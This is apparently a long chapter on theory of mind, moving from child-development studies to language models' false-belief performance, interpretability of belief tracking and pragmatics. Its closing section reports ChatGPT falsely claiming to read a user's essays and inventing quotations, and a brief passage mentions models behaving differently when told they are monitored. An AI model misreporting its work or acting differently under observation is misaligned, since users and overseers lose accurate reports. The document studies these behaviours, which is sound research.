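Training experiments give better evidence of cause than studies of deaf people, which compare groups that differ in many ways besides language. In 2003, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained 60 preschoolers who had failed tests of both false belief and complements. Each child was trained on complements, relative clauses (as in "the girl who is running") or false beliefs. Training on complements also improved the children's performance on theory-of-mind tasks. Training on relative clauses did not, so practice with complicated grammar was not enough. Training on false beliefs improved theory of mind without improving the children's grasp of complements, so learning complements is one way to learn about beliefs but perhaps not a necessary one.

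Heidemarie Lohmann and Tomasello found something similar in the same year. They showed three-year-olds deceptive objects, such as a pen that looks like a flower. Children who only saw the objects did not improve on false-belief tasks, but children improved if an adult also talked with them about what the objects seemed to be and what they were, even without words like "think". Hearing complements without seeing the objects also helped, and children who got both the conversation and the complements improved most. Conversation about different points of view therefore seems to help on its own.

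Heyes argues that people learn to read minds from their culture, much as they learn to read print. In a 2014 article with Chris Frith, she accepts that infants are born with mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about behaviour, but argues that deliberate reasoning about what others think is a skill that each generation passes on to the next by talking about it. Nobody thinks that humans evolved a special ability to read print, yet literate adults read quickly and without effort, and specific parts of their brains come to support reading. On this view, the ease with which adults read minds does not show that the skill is innate either.

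The comparison with learning to read is limited because a child learning to read can already talk to the teacher, while a child learning about minds through conversation must first be able to follow what the adult is talking about. Heyes's view therefore still requires some simpler social ability before language, such as joint attention. It also does not explain by itself how people first came to have concepts such as belief. But it does give a reason to expect that explicit theory of mind can be learned from words, which is good news for anyone who hopes a machine could learn it from text.

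### What 41 language models learned from text

Researchers can use language models to test how much language alone can teach. A model trained only on text has never followed anyone's gaze, so if it tracks beliefs, it must have learned to do so from words. In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues wrote a new set of false-belief stories and gave them to people and to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model's answers depended somewhat on what the characters knew, but less than people's answers did.

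Results from one model are a poor basis for conclusions about text in general, and OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test with 41 models whose parameters are public. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the story ends "David thinks the wine is in the". In the matching version, David is there when Marta moves the wine. The researchers wrote 16 versions of each of 12 such stories, for a total of 192 passages. The versions also varied the last sentence and the order in which the two places were mentioned, so that a model could not do well by repeating the place mentioned last.

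For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible endings:

log odds = log *P*(garage) − log *P*(fridge)

A positive value means that the model gave the garage, where the wine started, the higher probability. It should be positive when David missed the move and negative when he saw it. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably in the right direction with what the character had seen. The best model chose the right place 74.5% of the time, and the average across models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 613 people in the 2023 study, who each read one passage, were right 82.7% of the time.

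Larger models were more accurate, by about 8 percentage points for a tenfold increase in parameters. The researchers also ran seven bigger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what characters knew, but the best got only 73.4% right. Asking a direct question instead of having the model complete a sentence made little difference.

### Whether text statistics explain how people answer

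Accuracy does not show whether models and people respond to the same things in a story, so Trott and colleagues tested whether a model's log odds could account for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. They first predicted each person's answer from the model's log odds, the wording of the last sentence and the order of the places. They then added whether the character had seen the move. If the log odds had captured everything in the text that leads people to their answers, this addition should not have improved the prediction, but it did for all 41 models. People were therefore using the character's knowledge in a way that the models' probabilities did not capture.

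The same models did account for a subtler effect. Some passages ended with "thinks", as in "John thinks the book is in the", and others with an action, as in "John looks for the book in the". People and most of the models were more likely to name the original location after "thinks", whether or not the character had seen the move. The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. GPT-3 had shown this bias in 2023, before the researchers looked for it in people.

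One likely reason is that speakers often say "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, because they could have said "knows" if they were sure it was true. A listener can infer this the same way the listener who hears "glasses" infers that the friend has no hat. But a model can learn the association without reasoning about the speaker, if "thinks" often comes before false statements in text. To answer correctly about David, it has to keep track of who was in the room when the wine moved, which is harder to learn from which words tend to appear together.

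The explain-away analysis shows what these models failed to learn from text, but the text could contain more than they extracted. Trott and colleagues found that larger models predicted people's answers better, so a still larger one might close the gap. Closing it would not prove that people learn theory of mind from language, because a model could match their answers by using shortcuts. The models in the study were also trained on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. If children depend on language to understand beliefs, they learn much more from each conversation than a model learns from the same number of words.

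Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial systems, although they think these could well do better. The developers of these systems do not disclose enough about their training, and post-training adds a good deal to what a model learns by predicting text. A high score from such a system would show that a machine can solve false-belief tasks, but not how much of the skill came from text alone.

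## How language models solve belief tasks

Leading language models now answer Sally–Anne questions almost perfectly. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) gave six models stories in which objects changed containers while a character was out of the room, and asked what the character believed a container held. The models were right 99.7% of the time without writing out any reasoning first. The 41 open models that Trott and colleagues tested did much worse, though on different stories.

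Models also do well on harder questions, especially reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports tests of GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four passed the Sally–Anne task, and only Grok made a mistake on questions about what one character believed about another's belief. Claude answered every question correctly in a test with up to five levels of nested mental states, more than the 10- and 11-year-olds in Moore's example could manage.

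High scores do not show how the models reached their answers. Psychologists have used the Sally–Anne story since 1985 and have published many versions of it, so a model could have learned how such stories usually end without learning to work out what anyone believes. Researchers have tried to find out which of these models learned by writing tests that can't be solved by following the familiar pattern, and by examining what happens inside a model as it answers.

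### Altered versions of familiar stories

The dispute began in 2023, when Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of better language skills. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis later wrote 40 new false-belief tasks for him, so that models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do.

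Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the standard stories. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone who can't see inside will believe the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes many cases like this in which GPT-3.5 passed the original task but still attributed a false belief to the character after a change meant the character would no longer have one.

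In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a wider set of tasks. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false belief and better on some tests of irony and indirect speech. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland point out that adults in Strachan's study also sometimes failed altered versions of the tasks. One such failure therefore doesn't prove that a model or a person has no theory of mind.

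Ullman's examples have been public since 2023, and newer models may have trained on them, so De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories that used the same kinds of change. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, writes "nike shoes" on it and then reads the label. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, and corrected this only when the researchers asked why. With reasoning switched on, it made mistakes on only two of the seven kinds of change.

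GPT-5 got half marks on one of those two kinds, and the other models scored zero on both. In one of the stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to a suitcase and leaves too. Claude's reasoning classified this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would come home and look on the chest. That is apparently wrong because a flower on top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would see at once that it was gone.

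De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Ullman's explanation fits at least as well, since Claude recognised a familiar story and gave its usual answer. The study used only 14 altered questions, so it shows that such mistakes still happen but not how common they are.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues built a program that searches for stories that models get wrong. It combines simple events, such as a character entering, leaving, moving an object or telling someone something, and varies each independently. On the stories it selected, GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was never right, according to Sahin and colleagues. The program chose these stories for their difficulty, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models do on ordinary stories. But if a model could reliably track beliefs through any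 sequence of events, the program would have found few stories that it got wrong. Both models date from 2024 and answer without a long chain of reasoning, so reasoning models may do much better.

### From stating a belief to predicting what someone will do

People attribute beliefs to others largely to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can go from attributing beliefs to predicting behaviour. In one of its 1,147 stories, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether paying was reasonable.

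| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question. These models did worse than that on behaviour because they tended to predict that people such as Mary would act on facts they had no way of knowing.

Larger models have the same weakness in a milder form. In a later version of the study, GPT-5 correctly identified what characters were aware of more than 95% of the time, but its accuracy fell by at least 30% when it had to predict their behaviour. The reasoning model o1-preview predicted behaviour better, with 84.1% accuracy.

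Some of this gap may come from how stories usually work. Readers expect a detail to matter, so a two-sentence story that opens with mouldy chips seems to lead up to someone discovering the mould. A model that has learned this from fiction might predict that Mary will find it. But Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three human annotators agreed that every part of it was valid, including what an unaware person would do next. In these stories, people can evidently set aside what the character doesn't know more reliably than most of the models could.

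Ackerman had the models themselves act on beliefs in a text-based game. The model is on a team with a character called B. At the end of each story, the experimenter asks one of the characters what is in a container, and a right answer earns that character's team a point. Before the question, the model can give up half a point to tell another character something or to ask for information, or it can pass without losing any points.

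Suppose C puts a ball in a box, B leaves the room, and C then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. If the experimenter is going to ask B what is in the box, the model should give up half a point to tell B about the banana. If B was still in the room when C made the switch, telling B would waste the half point.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, and ten people, who found the game fairly easy. When they could reason in writing, the best models were close to perfect. Without written reasoning, no model older than GPT-5 did better than chance. Some newer ones did as well as people when they had to judge what B knew or believed, but their most common mistake was still telling B things that B already knew.

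Without written reasoning, no model reliably recognized when it lacked information. In these stories, the model's character leaves the room while others stay, so the contents of the box may have changed and the model should ask B. Models usually passed instead of asking, as though the contents could not have changed. Children seem to develop a similar awareness of their own ignorance only after the age of five.

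Two further experiments help explain the failures. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each character knew, models that had chosen correctly 64% of the time in the true- and false-belief stories did so 97% of the time. So they understood the rules but had trouble turning the story into a usable account of who believed what. Scores fell when a character's knowledge changed more times, while adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect. We would expect this pattern if the models track beliefs but can keep only a limited number of changes in order.

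### Beliefs that change and players who know different things

Conversation often requires people to remember what someone used to think. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) describes a test of this ability in six language models. The models read conversations in which someone's belief changes, then answered questions with four options. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day, and learns partway through that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The models were right 63.9% of the time about what someone believed after the change, but only 27.7% of the time about what the person had believed before it, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

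A tutor needs this ability to see where a student went wrong, so the weakness would matter if current models shared it. But the most capable model in the study was Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, which scored 40.9% on earlier beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model write the conversations and did not test people on them, so some of the questions may be hard for people too.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model with a game in which two copies of the model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy has a profession. One word fits the first copy's profession, one fits the second's, one loosely fits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. A gardener and a cook might see "spade", "oven", "herb" and "time".

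The best choice depends on who knows what. If both players know both professions, they should meet at "herb". If the gardener knows that the other player is a cook, but the cook knows nothing about the gardener, they should both choose "oven", because the cook has no reason to think of spades or herbs. If neither knows the other's profession, their best chance is "time". The instructions make clear to both players what each of them knows.

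Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when both players knew the professions or only one did. When one player knew more than the other, most of the 13 other models chose the expected word in only 20–30% of games, usually because the better-informed player overlooked its partner's ignorance. Even Gemini struggled when neither player knew anything about the other, unless prompted to think about the other player's knowledge. Gemini's strong results may be partly because it also generated the scenarios, and a model might find its own associations between words and professions easier to guess.

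Other games reward a player for outguessing an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who can work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adjusted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people, and most of the older models earned less. GPT-5 did better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors in which opponents differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned. It also outscored people in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, which tested whether models can change others' beliefs through action.

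Earnings are an imperfect measure of how well a player understands an opponent. When Sohail and colleagues had three of the older models predict the employer's choice before making their own, all three earned more, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. Its gain cannot have come from reading the opponent correctly. Choices alone rarely show how a model arrived at them, so some researchers look at the model's internal workings.

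### How a model looks up what a character believes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which it updates in dozens of successive layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. This is how the information the model needs for its answer reaches the last token of a question.

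Researchers can find out what a component does by patching it. They run the model on two prompts that differ in only one respect, then copy only the component's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes as they predicted, the component carried the information that differed between the prompts.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used this method on Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers then ask what Carla believes the cup contains. They proposed that the model finds the answer in stages:

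1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. Alongside each drink, it stores the marks of the character and object that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks for the drink stored with their marks, and finds that it is the second one.
4. It uses the mark "second drink" to look up the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback, because the model matches a marker at the end of the text with a copy earlier in the text and retrieves the information stored beside that copy.

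To test this, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and has tea, and copied the model's state at the last token from the second story into the first. When they did this in a late layer, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", because the model had already looked up the word. When they did it somewhat earlier, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both questions. The account predicts this, because at that stage the state contained only the mark "first drink", and the first drink in Bob and Carla's story is beer. Memorising how such stories end would not explain the answer "beer".

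Prakash and colleagues found that when a story says one character can observe another, the model uses a further lookback to add the observed character's actions to what the observer knows. In these stories, a character who misses an event just doesn't know about it, so the right answer is "unknown". The Sally–Anne task is harder because the character has a definite but false belief.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied that conflict in smaller models. Their prompts were as simple as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models stored a colour in the same way whether it was Anna's belief or the truth. A separate part of the model's state, at the end of the question, determined which colour it reported. When the researchers removed this part from the model OLMo 2, its accuracy about beliefs fell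 from 96% to zero, and it tended to report the real colour instead.

### The same heads for beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues tested whether models use these mechanisms only for beliefs. They compared three kinds of task, mainly in the model Qwen2.5-14B:

- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Bob drives it to Juniper Lane, either after she has gone or while she watches. Where would Alice go to find it?
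- **Photograph.** A photographer takes a picture of the truck, either before or after Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- **Python code.** A program creates a list *a* and then a second list *b*. If it does this with `b = a.copy()`, later changes to *a* leave *b* as it was. If it does this with `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, and *b* changes too. What does *b* contain?

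In each task, a representation of the world either has or hasn't become outdated. To separate whether it is outdated from the answer, the researchers paired prompts with the same answer. In one story, a truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has left, so she would look on Elm Avenue. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches, so she would also look on Elm Avenue.

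If a head carries the information that Alice's belief is outdated, copying its output from the first story into the second should make the model answer "Juniper Lane", as if Alice had missed the move. A head that carried only the answer could not have this effect, because the answer is "Elm Avenue" in both stories.

The researchers scored each of the model's 1,920 heads by how far patching it moved the model towards the predicted answer:

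*s* = [*f*\*(*y*₁) − *f*\*(*y*₀)] − [*f*(*y*₁) − *f*(*y*₀)]

Here *y*₀ is the correct answer to the prompt, *y*₁ is the answer expected after the patch, and *f* and *f*\* are the scores the model gives an answer before and after the patch. A positive *s* means the head moved the model in the predicted direction.

The heads that mattered most for whether a belief was outdated were in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. In a second set of story pairs, the answer changed but whether Alice's belief was outdated did not. The most important heads for these pairs were in layers 36 to 46, and the two groups shared only five heads. When both the answer and whether the belief was outdated changed, adding the two earlier sets of scores predicted the new scores almost exactly (*r* = 0.98). The model therefore seems to compute whether a belief is outdated and then retrieve the matching location.

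A further experiment connected these two steps. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's state in false-belief and true-belief stories, then removed it just before the later heads in false-belief stories. Those heads had attended mainly to the old location, but now attended more to the new one. When the researchers added the difference in true-belief stories, the heads attended more to the old location.

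Mostly the same heads did this in all three tasks. Surprisingly, the pattern of scores for outdated beliefs correlated more strongly with the pattern for copied Python lists (0.90) than with the pattern for photographs (0.76). The patterns for photographs and lists correlated at 0.85.

Tasks with similar patterns could still use different signals, so Sahin and colleagues took the signal for "outdated" from one task and added it to the same 22 heads in another. The table gives its effect as a percentage of the effect of the second task's own signal.

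| Task the model was doing | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal from photographs changed answers about Alice's beliefs slightly more than the signal from beliefs did. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker, perhaps partly because the researchers had picked these heads for their role in belief tasks. The heads probably share a general signal, but given the low figures for code, they may also carry something specific to each task.

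In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location always comes first in the text, so the heads might be picking out the first location rather than the outdated one. The researchers tested this with code, where they could vary the position of the answer, and found that the heads' activity tracked whether the answer was outdated much more closely than it tracked position.

Steele, Wen and Han reached a similar conclusion with other models and methods in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026). They compared beliefs with paintings, dreams, films, the past and things that might have been. For example, a flower can be red in reality but purple in a portrait, and the model has to keep track of which colour belongs where. The part of the model's state that selected the right colour for one type of context also worked for the others, and belief did not stand out from the other contexts.

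### The brain region that responds to false beliefs

Neuroscientists had already used photographs to look for a part of the brain devoted to thinking about minds. An outdated photograph and an outdated belief both conflict with reality, so any extra brain activity for the belief should come from thinking about a mind. Several studies found that the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs with the same content. Some researchers have questioned whether the comparison isolates theory of mind or partly reflects demands on memory.

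People therefore seem to have specialised machinery, while Sahin and colleagues found only general machinery in models. But the brain region and the attention heads appear to do different jobs. Activity in the region varies with what a person thinks, and is much the same whether the thought is true or false. The mid-layer heads respond to whether a representation is outdated, and much less to what it represents.

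Comparing beliefs with photographs also cancels out the brain activity the two tasks share, so it would miss a general detector of outdated information in people. People may well have one, since Deborah Zaitchik found when she introduced the photograph task in 1990 that preschoolers had trouble with outdated photographs as well as false beliefs.

A closer match for the brain region would be a part of the model that represents only what people think. The experiments by Steele and colleagues are evidence against such a part in the models they studied, because those models stored what Anna believed in the same way as what was true. However, the models only had to report a colour. Brain studies use stories about what people think and why, which would make more use of any specialised machinery.

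### Whether a general mechanism can be theory of mind

One could conclude that these models have no theory of mind. The heads that handle Alice's belief also handle copied lists in Python programs, which a system can follow without understanding minds. On this view, the false-belief task measures how well a system keeps track of outdated information. A photograph can also be outdated, but it has no desires and does not act on what it shows. Understanding a belief includes knowing how it combines with what a person wants to produce an action. A gap in this knowledge could explain why so many models in *SimpleToM* correctly identified that Mary was unaware of the mould but still mispredicted her behaviour.

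A language model could solve belief tasks with a general mechanism and still have theory of mind. People's abilities often rely on parts of the brain that have other uses. People probably use some of the same memory to keep track of who left a room and where they parked the car, and this doesn't show that they fail to understand minds. De Haan and colleagues go further and treat behaving as if one had theory of mind as equivalent to having it. That seems too generous, since a system could pass every test so far with a method that would fail the next one. But such a system is unreliable because its method is narrow, and a mechanism that works for beliefs, photographs and code is less narrow than memorising a story.

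The patching experiments may also have intervened too late in the model's computation to find what is special about beliefs. Before a model can mark Alice's belief as outdated, it has to work out that she did not see the truck move. For a photograph, it has to work out when the photographer took it, and for a list, whether the program copied it. Sahin and colleagues patched heads at the last token of the prompt, when the model had probably already done this. Models' answers about beliefs do depend on what people can see. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two painters a character had watched, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about the character's belief in 99% of cases. Nobody has yet shown which parts of the model work out what a character saw, or whether the same parts also work out what a camera could have recorded.

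Some evidence suggests that language models have parts that specialise in belief. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia, a family of small open models, and in OLMo. Disabling these heads impairs the models' ability to distinguish facts from what people believe. But the researchers chose the heads for their importance in belief tasks, and the heads that Sahin and colleagues found would have passed the same test. Showing that the belief heads serve only beliefs would require testing them on tasks about photographs and code too.

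Sahin and colleagues found no mechanism specific to beliefs, but they don't rule one out, and they leave open whether the models also reason about minds. Their stories contain one change and two possible places, so knowing that Alice's belief is outdated is enough to find the answer. If Alice, Bob and Carla had each left at a different time while the truck moved between four streets, the model would also have to keep track of who believed what. The lookbacks that connect Carla with her cup and her coffee could do this, and they may work together with the general signal.

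It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the models that do best. The patching experiments examine how a model produces an answer directly. In Ackerman's game, the most successful models often repeated the events in writing and updated what each character knew as they went, so they did part of the tracking in the text. Sahin and colleagues' method, as they used it, would not show how a model generates each step of that text.

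For the argument about AI, where this ability came from matters more than whether it counts as theory of mind. The belief heads in Pythia formed during pretraining, as the model learned to predict text, and its performance on belief tasks changed along with them. Training in reasoning has since made models much more reliable. Premise 3, that text does not supply the social part of language, therefore looks wrong about tracking false beliefs. If the mechanism is as general as it seems, models may have learned part of it from text that isn't about minds, such as programs that copy lists and stories about photographs.

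## Whether language models have and recognise communicative intentions

A system can keep track of what someone believes without trying to change it. According to Heintz and Scott-Phillips, communication also requires a speaker who wants to affect what someone thinks and a listener who recognises this. In February 2023 they predicted that AI would not achieve human-like competence in language "unless and until it meets the difficult engineering challenges presented by ostensive communication".

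Language models have improved greatly since then, mostly through methods that Heintz and Scott-Phillips did not have in mind. Their forecast is therefore a way to test premise 3, that text does not supply the social part of language.

### What the forecast required

People can communicate with a word, a raised glass or a slow mouthful of berries, so no particular behaviour makes an act ostensive. The informative intention behind it does. An engineer therefore can't just train a machine to produce the right signals. Heintz and Scott-Phillips thought it would take a pair of agents, each with two things:

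- goals about the other's mental states, such as wanting the other to believe that the berries are edible
- a model of the other's goals, and of how the other might try to achieve them

Words would come later, as one means of achieving these goals. Heintz and Scott-Phillips knew of no language model built in this order. The closest were Bayesian models similar to the Rational Speech Act model.

They were replying to three AI researchers from Waymo, Mila and DeepMind. *Expression unleashed in artificial intelligence* (Tolstaya, Gupta and Hughes, 2023) had treated the theory as a guide to building more versatile machines. In research on emergent communication, artificial agents invent their own signals while learning to solve a task together. The resulting code usually lacks the structure of human language, and people can't interpret it. People, by contrast, can often improvise a signal that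 a stranger understands the first time.

Tolstaya and colleagues wanted designers to make Gricean reasoning a basic objective instead of a "supplementary bolt-on". For example, an agent could use a model of its own behaviour to work out what another agent was trying to communicate. They also wanted agents to learn where others could choose whether to work with them, since artificial agents that can choose partners have learned to cooperate. They thought it unclear whether training on data alone could lead to open-ended intelligence.

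Self-driving cars show why data might not be enough. A driver stuck in traffic may turn her front wheels to show other drivers that she wants to change lanes. A self-driving car can learn from recordings how people usually drive, but other drivers also react to what the car itself does, and the recordings may contain nothing like its current situation. The car has to consider what its movements will lead other drivers to expect.

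### How well models recognise what people imply

An implicature is something a speaker implies without saying it. Suppose Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." She implies that Bo could buy them. If she then adds that Cai must have found someone by now, she cancels the implicature, and Bo should reconsider whether to buy the drinks.

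Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested whether models including GPT-5.4 could follow both steps. They used 271 examples that two linguists had checked. The table shows how often people and the best model for each kind of example accepted what the speaker had implied.

| Kind of example | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
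| "Some" used to imply "not all" | 100% | 100% |
| Causes implied in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% |
| Short invented conversations | 91% | 81% |
| Real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% |

The perfect score in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because two of the models also got every "some" example right when the researchers hid what the speaker had said. Those models evidently treated "not all" as likely anyway.

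The low score on telephone conversations is also hard to interpret. Every other model in the comparison scored below chance there, so they leaned towards answering "false". In one example, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course," and the model has to decide whether it is true that the speaker golfs near home. A cautious reader might say that this doesn't follow. People had the easier task of rating how likely the statement was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted a success if people rated it above their average for all statements. About half of the other statements followed a remark that cancelled them.

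The comparison is fairer for cancellation, because both people and models only had to find the statement less likely than before. In the telephone conversations, people did so 92% of the time and the best model 84%. GPT-5.4 seldom revised its answers in the right direction. But the researchers estimated its confidence from ten answers, so if it had already called a statement true all ten times, a supporting remark could not raise the estimate.

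Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, tested language models on indirect requests and other questions that people use for more than getting information. "Don't you feel cold?" means "Please close the window" when a timid guest says it to a host sitting by a draughty window. In other situations it could be an offer to turn on the heating or a suggestion to put on a jacket. The models had to choose among five interpretations. On 400 difficult examples, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%, while people averaged 88%.

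Some of the mistakes were uncharitable interpretations. In one example, an older sibling asked a younger one who was struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

The size of this gap partly reflects how Arai and Ren chose the examples. They kept only those on which at least four of five people agreed, and selected many of the difficult ones because models had disagreed with people on them. Models would presumably do better on a random sample. GPT-4 had already beaten people at irony on some of the tests Strachan and colleagues ran in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, rates models well below people at pragmatics in general, but relies on a benchmark from 2024.

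A model can also recognise what someone wants and fail to act on it. For example, someone who shares a finished project may want recognition but get a critique of the code. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect whether the sender wanted recognition or evaluation. The probe worked in six models from four families, and also in versions that had only been pretrained. Yet by default, three of the six models did not respond to what the sender wanted. If the pretraining result holds up, models learn to distinguish at least some intentions just by predicting text. However, a probe alone does not show that the model uses the information it detects.

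Heintz and Scott-Phillips propose a stricter test for other animals, which researchers could also give to models. The experimenter keeps the message the same and changes only what the audience knows about the communicator's knowledge. For example, if Bo knows that Aya has already seen the drinks in the fridge, her remark about Cai can hardly be a request to buy some. Arai and Ren changed the whole situation from one example to the next, so their results don't show whether models use this kind of information.

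### Whether models choose words for a particular listener

A speaker with an informative intention should also say different things to people who know different things. Few experiments test this directly. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) comes close. It reports on models that describe an object in a picture so that a listener can find it. The models gave shorter and more humanlike descriptions after training with estimates of where a listener looks while listening, but these descriptions were more often ambiguous. Some models trained only on the listener's final choice were easier to understand, though this training could also produce descriptions that averaged 24 words. The models learned how people search a picture, which is different from keeping track of what a listener already knows.

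Models also change their style for an audience. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), they wrote longer messages when told they had an audience and used a wider vocabulary when told someone was monitoring them. These findings again concern who is present, not what those people know.

Ackerman's team game is better evidence, because a model had to decide whether a teammate needed information. The best models could adjust what they said based on what the teammate knew, but they did so less reliably when they had to answer immediately.

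### Changing beliefs by planning and acting

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to produce beliefs in other characters without talking to them. A model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, it could send him there to see it, send him out and then move the machine. Harder goals involved one character's belief about another's belief, or several beliefs at once.

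The 600 tasks had settings ranging from a hospital to a wedding reception. Forty people also did 15 tasks each in a drag-and-drop version. To test whether acting was harder than understanding, the researchers also gave the models stories in which the target beliefs were already in place and asked questions about them. The table covers the 440 tasks with a false belief and leaves out two older models that almost never succeeded by acting.

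| | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 was the only model that did better than people, but it was also the worst of these four at answering the questions. In 74 tasks it produced the right beliefs even though it got a question about the matching story wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at problems that call for action. A model that wrongly answers a question about someone's belief may still be able to influence that belief.

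GPT-5's success varied more between settings than people's did, although moving the same puzzle from a hotel to a military base should make no difference. This suggests that the model relies partly on associations with particular words. The characters were also unusually easy to influence, since they went wherever the model sent them and had no plans of their own.

The task resembles Mary eating berries where Peter will see her, without letting him know that she's doing it for his benefit. To succeed, the model has to plan how to affect someone's beliefs, which is close to having an informative intention. It doesn't need a communicative intention, because the characters never have to recognise that anyone is trying to inform them. The model also doesn't need to work out the characters' goals, because they have none.

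Success in conversation would not necessarily show that a language model has or recognises communicative intentions. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that models can persuade people without planning that draws on theory of mind.

### What a chatbot means by a false sentence

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised each one. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not opened the links, and it quoted lines she had never written.

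Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, use this conversation to separate whether the sentence meant anything from whether ChatGPT meant anything by it. They think the sentence had its ordinary English meaning and was false. In their view, this requires no mind, because a sentence's meaning depends on the conventions of a language, and even people sometimes say things other than what they have in mind. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also argues that models can use words meaningfully without having mental states, because the words belong to a language that already exists.

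Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a sentence has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If someone writes "I'll meet you at the bank", something has to determine whether they mean the river or the building. But if ChatGPT's sentence had no meaning, it could not have been false, and Guinzburg could have complained only about her own interpretation of it. It seems better to accept that the sentence was meaningful, which leaves open what ChatGPT meant by it, if anything.

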